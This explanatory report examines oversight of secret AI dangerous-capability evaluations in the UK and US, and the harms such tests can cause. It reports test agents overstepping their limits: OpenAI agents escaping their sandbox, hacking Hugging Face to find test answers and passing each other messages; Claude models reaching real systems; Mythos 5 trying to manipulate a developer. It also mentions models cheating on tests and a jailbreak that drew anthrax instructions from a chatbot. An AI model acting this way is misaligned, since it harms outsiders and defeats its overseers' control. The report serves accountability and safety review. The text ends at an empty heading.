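# Independent ethics review of secret AI capability tests, and complaint and appeal when a security clearance is required

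## What is a secret test of an AI model's dangerous capabilities?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can help with, or carry out, something gravely harmful, such as building a weapon or attacking a computer network. AI developers run these tests on their own models before release. Outside evaluators run them at the developers' invitation, and several governments have set up institutes that run them too. Much of this work is secret. Some of it is classified, meaning that a government restricts it under its secrecy rules and that disclosing it to unauthorised people can be a crime. Other work is confidential, meaning that a contract or company policy keeps it private.

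A hospital or university that plans a risky experiment on people normally has to submit the plan to an independent committee first, and a participant who is harmed has somewhere to complain. With a secret test of an AI model, anyone who wants to review the plan or hear a complaint first needs permission to see the facts.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government tester, has written about its methods at some length. The British government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and it took its current name in February 2025. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a staff of about 100 from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, and a session in which four experts tried to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. The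 chatbot refused at first, but after the experts ran a program that sent it thousands of automated prompts, it produced a list of materials and a set of instructions.

### From the threat to the report

Suppose a government wants to know whether an unreleased model would help people with no training in biology plan hazardous biological work. Scientists with security clearances run the study in a closed facility. They recruit volunteers, give half of them the model with its safeguards reduced and the other half an ordinary search engine, and compare the two groups' plans. This example is invented, but the design is standard, and evaluators call it an uplift study.

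Evaluators start by asking who might cause harm, by what route, and where along that route a model could make a difference. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an October 2024 post, describes how the institute does this risk modelling. It adds that detailed modelling often needs highly sensitive information about particular paths to harm and the people who might take them. Secrecy therefore often begins before anyone tests a model.

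Evaluators can't responsibly ask volunteers to carry out the dangerous task itself, so they write proxy tasks, which are harmless but require the same skills. In the closed facility, volunteers might plan an innocuous procedure of similar difficulty. The test depends heavily on that similarity, and AISI wants domain experts and evidence to support the claim that a proxy stands in for the real task.

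Studies with volunteers are slow and expensive, but evaluators have cheaper formats. One is a set of questions that software marks. Another is the "capture the flag" exercise, in which a model acting on its own over many steps has to find a hidden item in a target computer system. A third is red teaming, in which specialists probe the model by hand. In 2024, AISI planned to use these in tiers. Automated tests would come first and take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If the results were worrying, testers would move on to manual work. If those results were also worrying, they would move on to full expert red teaming and perhaps an uplift study with volunteers, which can take several weeks.

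AISI writes, reviews and approves the experiments and a draft of the report before it receives the model, because developers often leave little time before release. It calls this preregistration. The practice is useful for independent review because a nearly complete written plan exists before any experiment runs. The plan lacks the final prompts and the exact technical set-up, which testers settle only once they have the model.

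Testers' access to the model varies. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts it into three grades. With black-box access, testers can send queries and read the output. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities behind the model's choice of words, and white-box access opens the whole system, including the means to retrain it. AISI asks for a "helpful-only" version, without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, and for the ability to switch off other safeguards and fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples). A determined attacker may get round the safeguards, so the testers want to know what the model can do without them. The model in the closed facility is therefore more likely to help with harm than the version the public will get.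 Testing time can also be very short. According to the same paper, AISI and Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Much of the work in running the test is elicitation, which means drawing out the model's abilities by rewording prompts, adding software tools, retraining the model or breaking its safeguards. Elicitation can completely change the result. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, give the example of GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited only 5% of the software flaws of one type in a benchmark. With better supporting software, the same model exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when it had several attempts. They conclude that a test can establish that a model has at least a certain ability, but not that it has no more. This makes it harder to review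 a test in advance, because the testers always have an honest scientific reason to try more elicitation.

Many tests involve no volunteers, and the model works alone in a sandbox, a walled-off computing environment. Such a test can still affect outsiders. AISI disclosed in its *Incident Report* (2026) that in July 2026 agents in one of its cyber tests took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The test had open internet access and ran with developers' filters switched off.

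Human experts or software then mark the results against a rubric, a list of what a good answer must contain. An uplift study measures the difference in success rates between volunteers who use the model and those who use the search engine. If 12 of 40 volunteers with the model write a workable plan (30%), and 6 of 40 with the search engine do (15%), the uplift is 15 percentage points. With groups that small, chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly one time in ten, so a careful statistician would want more volunteers.

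Finally, AISI reports its findings to the developer and shares some of them with other parts of government. In *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), AISI committed to publishing "a select portion" of its results, leaving out anything proprietary, sensitive or related to national security. AISI is not a regulator, and the developer decides whether to release a model. Developers' own public reports can also lack detail. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, says that many of these reports omit how the test was run, what the results were, or how they informed the judgement of danger.

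### Classified and confidential

The two kinds of secrecy have different owners and protect different things, and a single test can involve both.

| Part of the test | Who wants it secret | Usual kind of secrecy | What disclosure could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat knowledge | The state | Classified | Show attackers a route to harm, or what the state knows about them |
| Tasks | The evaluator | Confidential; classified if they draw on classified threat knowledge | Let a developer prepare a model for the test |
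| Model | The developer | Confidential | Give away trade secrets and ways round the safeguards |
| Results | All of them | Either | Point attackers to what the model does well |

*Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) set four conditions for classifying information in the United States. An official with the proper authority had to make the decision. The information had to belong to the government, come from work by or for it, or be under its control. It had to fall into a listed category, such as weapons of mass destruction or the vulnerabilities of systems that bear on national security. The official also had to be able to describe the damage that disclosure could do. The levels were Top Secret, Secret and "Confidential", which is unrelated to company confidentiality.

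Under the second condition, a private company's model is not classified merely because it is dangerous, but a report the company writes for a government agency may be. The order also let officials classify a compilation of individually unclassified facts if together they revealed something new and damaging. A question set about weapons could meet that standard even if every answer came from a public library.

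In Britain, the Cabinet Office's *Government Security Classifications Policy* (2024) sorts government information into OFFICIAL, SECRET and TOP SECRET. Most of it is OFFICIAL, which requires only a pre-employment check to see. AISI handles evaluations under the government's procedures for commercially sensitive information, with extra measures of its own. An outsider may therefore need only the consent of AISI and the developer, not a security clearance, to see some of the material AISI withholds.

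Confidentiality rests on agreements between companies and testers. Charnock and colleagues write that developers fear a leak could expose a model's design, weaknesses in its filters and methods for getting round them, or damage their reputation by revealing worrying behaviour. Obama's order forbade officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking or error or to prevent embarrassment. A company, by contrast, does not have to justify secrecy before it asks a tester to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

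Evaluators also keep secrets from developers. AISI withholds the details of its methods so that nobody can manipulate the results, and it has asked for guarantees that developers will not log its queries. According to The New York Times, developers do not tell AISI's researchers how they train their leading models. Quite possibly no single person sees the threat knowledge, the tasks and the model's inner workings together, and a reviewer who wanted all three would have to negotiate with more than one owner.

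### Clearance and need-to-know

A security clearance is a government's decision that a person may be trusted with classified information up to a given level. In Britain, regular access to SECRET material requires a Security Check, and regular access to TOP SECRET material requires the more thorough Developed Vetting. A cleared person may open a particular file only if they also have a need-to-know, meaning that their work requires the information in it. American rules require a favourable background investigation, a need-to-know and a signed non-disclosure agreement.

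AISI says it applies the principle by dividing its staff into groups, each with a list of names, and by giving one code name to each main AI company and another to each pre-release test. Even a colleague with the same clearance may not know which model is being tested.

The same rule limits what a cleared reviewer can do, meaning someone from outside the body under review who holds the necessary clearance. Somebody has to decide that the reviewer's work requires the file, and that person is often close to the programme. Under the Cabinet Office policy, the person who creates a document marked "RECIPIENTS ONLY" should keep strict control over who receives it beyond the first named readers. Unless a law or a standing agreement recognises review as a reason to see the file, the people running a test can refuse access to a fully cleared critic without breaking any rule.

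### Why state evaluators say they need secrets

When the British government set up the institute, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) argued that only governments could run evaluations on national-security questions, because such evaluations "require access to very sensitive knowledge". AISI's *Our Research Agenda* (May 2025) names the National Cyber Security Centre, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and "the national security community" among the sources of that knowledge. The agenda describes the institute's work on cyberattacks in some detail but omits its work on dual-use science, which would include the invented biology study.

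Barnett and Thiergart, who work outside government at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, give an independent reason to take the argument seriously. A test for misuse is reassuring only if the testers are better than the attackers at drawing out what the model can do. Information about how skilled the best state-backed attackers are is classified, so evaluators without access to it have to guess how good they need to be.

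DSIT's "only" is still too strong, because companies also test their own models for chemical and biological misuse. *STREAM (ChemBio)* would have little to standardise if they did not. There is a good case for using secret knowledge to choose a realistic threat and to judge what a score means against a real adversary. The case is weaker for the steps in between. A reviewer would often not need to learn what any intelligence agency knows to examine the number of volunteers, what the scientists tell them, whether they can leave, and whether the model can reach the internet.

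### Four things called oversight

Officials and companies use the word "oversight" for at least four different checks, and a test can pass one of them and fail another.

Technical validation checks whether the test measures what it is meant to measure. In the closed facility, the validator would ask whether the innocuous procedure needs the same skills as the hazardous one, and whether 40 volunteers per group are enough. At AISI, research directors and external advisers comment on evaluations during preregistration, and a separate team stress-tests the institute's own claims and methods.

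Security authorisation covers whether these people may hold this material in this building and on these machines. The Cabinet Office policy allows access to information only with assurance that suitable controls on staff, premises, procedures and technology are in place. An authorising officer can approve the facility and the staff list without considering how the study affects the volunteers. After the July incident the institute tightened its controls, and on 1 October 2026 AISI published an update on the changes and the remaining work.

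Ethics review asks whether the study should go ahead, and on what conditions, given how it might affect participants and other people. Reviewers consider whether volunteers understand what they are joining if the scientists may not tell them everything, whether they can leave, and what happens if one of them learns something hazardous and goes home with it. For most federally supported research on human beings in the United States, a committee called an institutional review board must answer such questions before the research begins. Whether that requirement covers a test like this one is a separate question. In 2024 AISI wrote that it was developing "robust processes for ethical oversight" of its research with human participants. That statement did not cover tests in which a model runs alone.

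Ethics review can pull against technical validation. The statistician wants more volunteers, and the ethics reviewer may want fewer people near the model.

An audit after the event establishes what happened, whether the people in charge followed the rules, and what should change. After the July incident, AISI began searching its past evaluations for similar behaviour. It also said it intended to have METR, an American non-profit evaluator, carry out an independent review, though the two were still settling its scope. An auditor works from records of what people and machines did, which is easier than predicting what they will do. In an advance review, someone other than the people running the test judges, before it starts, whether it may go ahead and under what conditions, with only the plan as evidence.

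## Who runs classified AI tests in the United States, and who checks them?

Three parts of the US federal government test AI models for dangers to national security or have orders to do so. A small testing centre in the Commerce Department has agreements to examine developers' models before release. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and defends government networks, has the deciding role in a newer classified programme on cyberattacks. The Energy Department, which looks after the nuclear stockpile, also works with developers. All three answer to the President. Neither the announcement of the latest Commerce agreements nor the executive order behind the cyber programme gives anyone outside the executive branch a say over a test before it runs.

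### The Commerce Department's agreements

The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Until autumn 2026 it was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's measurement and standards body. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed earlier agreements, which brought the total to five developers, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*.

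NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. Developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, much as AISI asks them to in Britain. The agreements also cover tests after release and let the centre share information with companies in the hope that they will voluntarily improve their products.

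It is unclear how much of this work is classified. According to NIST, the agreements "support testing in classified environments". Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* went further and reported that the models will be tested in such environments. NIST's wording establishes that the agreements allow classified tests, but not how many of the 40 evaluations were classified, or whether any were. At least one of the centre's evaluations is public, and it concluded that the Chinese model DeepSeek lagged on accuracy, security and cost.

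Staff from other agencies may join an evaluation. They also give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national-security specialists from across government that the centre convenes. The taskforce is the closest thing in the announcement to an independent check, but its members come from the same government, some may help run the tests, and NIST does not say the taskforce can stop a test.

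The centre also has few people to spare to check its own plans. It lacks the big companies' manpower, technical staff and computing power, according to Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, whom Gold (2026) quoted in *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*. Microsoft, which regularly tests its own models, told Gold that the centre adds technical, scientific and national-security expertise.

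NIST doesn't say in its announcement who approves a test plan, and it doesn't mention volunteers or harm to outsiders. The announcement is a press release of a few paragraphs, so these omissions are weak evidence about what the centre does internally. The earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were no more open. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, notes that they did not provide for public transparency about testing.

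### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. He had called off an earlier signing because, he said, he didn't want the federal government to slow innovation. Section 3, on testing, covers only "advanced cyber capabilities", so the invented biology study in the closed facility would fall outside it. The Commerce centre could still run a similar study under its own agreements.

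*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order published in the Federal Register, gives three officials 60 days to do the work. They are the Treasury Secretary; the Defense Secretary (called the Secretary of War in the order), acting through the Director of the NSA; and the Homeland Security Secretary, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks. They must consult the White House Chief of Staff through the National Cyber Director, the President's science and technology assistant, and the Commerce Secretary through the Director of NIST.

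Their first task is to develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for scoring and comparing models. The process must measure how good models are at cyber operations and set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Officials share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer isn't guaranteed to see how its own model scored.

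The Director of the NSA then makes the determination in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the science and technology assistant, the Director of CISA and, as appropriate, other Defense Department representatives. This second list does not include NIST. Officials must consult the government's civilian testers there about the programme as a whole, but do not have to consult them about where to set the threshold or which models pass it.

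The order is unclear about who decides whether a particular model meets the designation. "Such a determination" follows a phrase about the threshold, so on a strict reading the Director decides only what the threshold is. Under the next paragraph, developers engage "the Federal Government" to find out whether their model meets the designation, but the order doesn't name the official who answers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads the order as giving both decisions to the Director. That is the more natural way to run such a programme, and the unpublished rules may settle the question.

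The second task is a voluntary framework for developers. The framework lets a developer ask whether a model under development is covered. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". It can also work with the government to choose those partners, who get early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

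Suppose a developer plans to give a new model to a group of banks and power companies on 1 October. If the developer joins the programme, it asks whether the model is covered, and if it is, the developer can hand it to the government from 1 September. The government's 30 days end when the banks and power companies get the model, even if public release comes weeks later or never happens. Some press reports describe the window as 30 days before public release, which is less precise than the order's text.

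The order doesn't specify what officials may do with the model during those 30 days. It makes access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure, and leaves the details to the framework. The Congressional Research Service interprets the 30 days as time for agencies to probe models for offensive and defensive cyber applications.

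Section 3 ends by specifying that it does not authorise a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models, so a developer can refuse to take part and still release its model. However, the same briefing mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities.

### No review body for the tests

The order creates no body to review individual tests. The officials on its two lists advise on the design of the programme, the threshold and the designation, but none of them has the job of deciding whether a particular test should go ahead.

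The listed requirements mainly protect the developer and its model from leaks and theft. A cybersecurity rule might also keep a test agent away from other people's computers, but the order doesn't require that. It contains nothing about volunteers, internet access during a test, or who must be told if it affects someone outside the test. Its closing provisions give no one enforceable rights and require agencies to carry it out "consistent with applicable law", so any research-ethics rule that already covers this work still applies.

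Because of this gap in the order, any internal review of the NSA's or CISA's model tests must be based on something else, and an outsider can't use the order to find out whether a review happened. The agencies may still review their tests, since agencies have procedures that a President doesn't need to repeat in an order.

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, objects that the Director both sets the standard and applies it, with no outside party in a position to catch errors. Its concern is technical validation, not whether a test puts anyone at risk, and it proposes having outsiders assess the standards.

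In its briefing, the Congressional Research Service cautions that major developers may decline to join, the definition of a covered model may be narrow, and 30 days may be too short to find the risks. The order relies on existing funds and leaves agencies' technical roles unclear. The Service also warns that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers. An advance reviewer might want to examine this risk, since the programme itself creates it.

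### The unpublished framework

The 60 days ended on 1 August. Two days later a White House official confirmed that the framework was final and that the administration would discuss it with industry the next day, but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

The benchmarks and thresholds are classified. The framework itself is unclassified, but the White House has also kept it from the public (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft. tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, a Croatian report relaying the American outlet Axios, adds that only developers and researchers who need the criteria and assessment method will receive them. It also cites a White House official, who explained that the administration won't necessarily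 publish a document just because it is unclassified.

An ethicist without a clearance could therefore lawfully read the framework if the White House shared it. Classification doesn't prevent the White House from publishing the parts that would matter most here, such as who approves a test and what happens when one goes wrong. The three companies that commented on the draft are also the ones whose models the government wants to test. They had more reason to look closely at confidentiality and timing than to ask about volunteers or bystanders.

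Later in August the White House told leading developers that the programme would exclude open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and alter, according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba*.

The framework was still unpublished in September. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that neither the administration nor the companies have to release the results of a review or say whether they took part. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, chose to say that the company had submitted its Astra model, and he called the process "productive". The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, has written to the White House to ask for the framework.

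### The NSA as tester and customer

On 27 August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency was talking to developers and wanted "access to all the models". He didn't say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). ExecutiveGov reported that he also didn't say whether any developer had given the agency an unreleased model or whether the voluntary arrangement was fully running.

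The NSA wants the models for more than testing. Kosiba said the agency was under pressure to acquire and deploy the technology faster because it was improving so quickly. Access could mean using a company-hosted service, running a model inside a government-controlled environment, or using one to test the security of classified networks. Under a separate directive of 5 June, National Security Presidential Memorandum-11 (NSPM-11), defence and intelligence agencies must get the most capable models to their staff quickly.

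The agency that judges how dangerous a model is at hacking is thus also a prospective user of the model, and could use those same abilities. This isn't evidence of bad faith. An agency that breaks into foreign networks probably knows better than anyone else in government what a skilled attacker could do with a model, which is why Barnett and Thiergart wanted such people to run the tests. But elicitation both measures an ability and develops it. A tester who spends three weeks building software that makes a model better at attacks ends up with a more accurate score and a better tool. A reviewer with no stake in using the tool would be useful at that point, but the order doesn't provide one.

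Kosiba said a human will always "double-, triple-check" what the models produce to make sure the agency complies with the law. But he was talking about the agency's use of AI, so we can't tell from his remark who checks the tests.

### CAISSI's position

By November the Commerce centre was a small division without a permanent leader, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also its acting director. The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

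It has also stopped publishing its research. In August, members of Congress began asking why public reports on the safety of certain AI systems had suddenly stopped. The White House did not respond to the agency's specific questions about the centre.

The most serious claim in the report is that the White House recently asked officials at the centre to report informally to one of its offices. Two former government officials told the Associated Press this, speaking anonymously to protect current staff from repercussions. The claim is plausible, but both sources have left government and are describing conversations that are still going on. Such an informal arrangement might leave no written order to examine.

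Critics quoted in the article fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others think closeness to the President could bring the centre more prominence and money. With more money, the centre could pay for a separate team to review its plans, but it would still answer to the people whose policies its findings might embarrass.

Publication also provides a kind of check, though only after a study is done. Outside scientists can spot a badly designed study from its published methods and object before the next one. Since the halt, this check is no longer available for the centre's unclassified work either.

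### Nuclear testing and the Energy Department

AI companies most need the government's help when testing their models for nuclear risk. A developer without cleared staff often can't tell whether a model's answer about weapon design is right, because the right answer is classified. Anthropic has said that the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains the nuclear stockpile, began assessing its Claude models for nuclear risk in 2024. The two later built a classifier that flags worrying conversations about nuclear weapons.

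NSPM-11, a newer basis for joint work, directs the Defense Secretary, the Energy Secretary, the Director of National Intelligence and the Director of the NSA to work with industry on the security of data centres and advanced AI, according to a summary by the Congressional Research Service. This could include joint testing, research and technical support. The stated aim is to protect AI systems, which is different from testing whether a chatbot can help someone build a bomb. The Congressional Research Service mentions no outside reviewer in its summary, but notes that Congress may oversee the work.

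An AI test about nuclear weapons is a good case for dividing a review into parts. The reviewer who checks the grading of answers about weapon design needs access to the secrets, but a reviewer who checks that the model runs on an isolated machine and that someone safely deletes the transcripts might need very few of them.

### The Super Intelligence Force and the bills in Congress

The White House's actions since September have mostly concerned checks on companies. On 29 September, six technology companies signed a voluntary one-page accord. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists the accord's measures as internal controls, an internal team to check that they work, audits and third-party evaluations. None of these measures covers tests that the government runs.

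Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October to coordinate federal AI policy. The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, leads it. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the force's reported charter names three vice chairs, including Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, and Scott Kupor, the director of the government's personnel office. The force has 120 days to report to the President on subjects including risks, civil liberties and standards for advanced models. It will also consider whether the law should require AI laboratories to report security breaches to the government.

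Kupor has said officials won't "just sit around and wait" for companies to report that they have done their work. In MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, he suggests that independent auditors could report to company boards while the government keeps the power to verify compliance. The same reasoning would support an independent check on the government's own testers, though he doesn't apply it to them. The task force's report could still address this, since its list of topics includes standards and civil liberties.

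Several bills in Congress would change who tests, and some would make testing compulsory:

- Representative Jay Obernolte's bill would put the Commerce centre into law and authorise its funding. The House science committee advanced it on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A centre that exists by statute would be harder to close or move quietly.
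- The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would oblige developers of covered models to give the NSA access before first release and again after substantial changes. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a 30-day evaluation with a possible 30-day extension. It would cover chemical, biological and radiological weapons as well as cyberattacks. Developers would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before deployment, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.
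- The FRONTIER Act, also Obernolte's, would require independent audits of developers and let the Commerce Secretary suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Senator Mark Warner's proposed SAFE AI Act would put NIST in charge of a process to test and verify models. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) summarises both.
- The ROOT CAUSE Act would set up a board inside CISA to investigate major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* says that the board would have no regulatory power and would need a majority vote to open an investigation.

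The Gottheimer bill would make review more pressing because it would make access compulsory. At present, a developer that dislikes how the NSA tests can withhold its model, which gives the agency some reason to be careful. The bill would remove that reason, and published descriptions of it mention no reviewer to compensate. Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviews. The government grants those clearances, so it could fix some of that shortage itself.

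The ROOT CAUSE board would act only after something had gone wrong. It might learn a great deal from an incident like the one AISI disclosed in July, if the incident counted as major and the board voted to examine it. The board would not help decide whether the next test should have internet access.

Democrats won majorities in both houses in the November elections, and Trump remains President. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act and may advance it without Obernolte. House members from both parties have also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to assess the causes of AI incidents and inform Congress's response. None of these bills, as their sponsors and the press describe them, would require an independent person to approve a government test in advance.

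### The programmes compared

In the table, "not public" means that the government has not disclosed the answer. An internal review may exist in any of these programmes.

| Programme | Who designs the test | Who approves it | Who sees the result | Does an outsider review it in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI's tests under its agreements with developers | CAISSI; evaluators from other agencies may take part | Not public | CAISSI and other agencies; how much each developer sees is not public | Not public |
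| Classified cyber benchmarking under Executive Order 14409 | Treasury, the NSA and CISA, after consulting White House officials and NIST | The NSA Director decides the threshold; who approves a single test is not public | Government officials; developers and researchers "as appropriate" | The order does not require it; practice is not public |
| Voluntary access of up to 30 days under the same order | Not public | The developer decides whether to hand over the model; the rest is not public | Not public; nobody has to publish results | The order does not require it; practice is not public |
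| Joint work with industry under NSPM-11, including the Energy Department, as the Congressional Research Service describes it | Defense, Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA, with industry | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

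## What harm can a test do that a reviewer might prevent?

A reviewer who reads a test plan in advance can prevent only the harm that the plan gives some sign of. Whoever monitors the test has to catch the rest. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that agents under test had targeted real people's systems. From their accounts, we can work out what a reviewer would have seen beforehand in each case. We have much less public evidence about leaks, harm to volunteers or alarm abroad, so the argument about those harms has to rely more on reasoning.

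### Outsiders whose systems an agent reaches

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an intruder had broken into its systems. OpenAI later traced the attack to its own agents and published a technical report on it. OpenAI had been measuring how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, with the filters that protect its public products switched off. The agents were supposed to stay inside a sandbox, but from 8 July they got out through a flaw in an internal service that supplied software packages. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems and downloaded four private code repositories. They attacked the company without being told to, because they had inferred that it might hold solutions to their test tasks.

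The attack followed two months of related incidents. On 8 May an agent in a training run, stuck on a task that needed online files, tried and failed to reach the internet through the same package service. By 26 May other agents had succeeded, and an internal team noticed some of the forbidden access. On 26 June agents in a cyber test took administrator control of the service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The service crashed on 4 July. OpenAI discovered the takeover on 5 July, shut the service down and blocked the routes it knew about. It resumed cyber tests on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again a day later.

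Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

A reviewer reading the plan in April would have learned that the filters were off and that many separate tests shared one service and one set of login details. The reviewer might then have asked what would happen if an agent attacked the service. Agents were already known to take shortcuts, since the Commerce Department's testing centre had published a write-up in December on how models cheat in tests where they act on their own, according to NIST. But even the software's maker didn't know about the flaws, and no reviewer could have found them by reading the plan.

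The restart on 7 July was a much better opportunity for a reviewer to prevent harm. By then agents had taken over the service that was supposed to contain them, and a reviewer could reasonably have refused permission to restart until OpenAI removed that service from the test environment, as it did after 20 July. But the reviewer would have depended on what the staff knew, and the leaders in charge of incident response did not yet understand that the agents were using the service to pass each other messages.

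The account of May and June comes from OpenAI alone. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, published a 91-page analysis of the agents' behaviour. But OpenAI had asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Most of the warnings a reviewer could have used fall outside those dates.

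Anthropic searched its own records after OpenAI's announcement. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, which Anthropic published on 30 July 2026, disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had examined 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found six affected ones, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler's note *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*. That is about one run in 23,500. The runs went back to April (Defense One, 2026).

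The incidents happened because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The written plan presumably described a closed environment, in which case a reviewer who only read it would have approved it. A reviewer who asked someone to try loading an outside web page from inside the sandbox would probably have found the mistake in minutes, without a security clearance or any knowledge of hacking. Monitoring should also have caught it. Anthropic found the incidents when another company's accident prompted it to review old transcripts, which suggests that nobody was watching the connection closely at the time.

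Advance review could have helped most in the case of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which counted 19 unsanctioned actions against outsiders across 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI's summary describes a single cyber challenge, while its technical paper, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes, refers to two. The paper dates the activity to 25–28 July and reports that the attempts failed and that AISI knows of no real-world harm. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that seven models took part and that Mythos 5 tried to manipulate a real software developer.

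Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* points out that AISI's agents had internet access by design, and contrasts this with the misconfiguration in Anthropic's own case. Anthropic has an obvious interest in the comparison because its model took most of the actions, but the distinction is real. AISI chose both the open access and the lack of filters before the first run. A reviewer could have asked why the challenge needed the whole internet and whether stored copies of a few websites would have been enough.

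The reviewer could not have predicted which model would misbehave, or how. A short trial might not have revealed the problem either. If every run had carried the same 10-in-122 chance of trouble, five trial runs would all have been trouble-free about two times in three. The chance was clearly higher for Mythos 5, so a trial with that model would have been more likely to reveal it. Catching the misbehavior was a job for monitoring. AISI contained the incident within roughly an hour of discovering it, but the activity was spread over four days.

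### Leaks to the public

A test can also harm people who have no connection with it if material from it leaks. That material could be a hazardous output, such as a transcript in which a model explains a step in making a weapon. It could also be the model itself, which testers ask for in a version without safeguards. If someone steals a copy, the developer can't withdraw it as it could a model it hosts.

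The most dangerous document in the invented biology study may well be the marking rubric, because it contains the right answers, while many of the volunteers' attempts in the transcripts are wrong. This is partly why the scientists use a harmless proxy task. A reviewer with biological expertise could check how much the rubric would help someone with the real task.

An agent that escapes can also give outsiders a way in, which could lead to leaks. The Hugging Face incident offers some indirect evidence of this risk. A GPT-5.6 agent copied a few rows from a private Hugging Face dataset into a public one. On 19 July other agents set up internet-facing gateways in OpenAI's cloud, which the company says potentially exposed a limited part of its internal research systems to outside traffic. OpenAI afterwards moved the stored copies of the research model's family into restricted storage and began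 changing their encryption keys.

A reviewer can check many of the safeguards against a leak by reading the test plan, including where the transcripts go, who may copy them, when they will be deleted, and whether the testers receive the model's files or only a remote connection to it. Only monitoring can detect an employee who copies a file against the rules, but it helps less with leaks than with a runaway agent, because the information may already be out by the time an alert arrives.

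### Participants and staff

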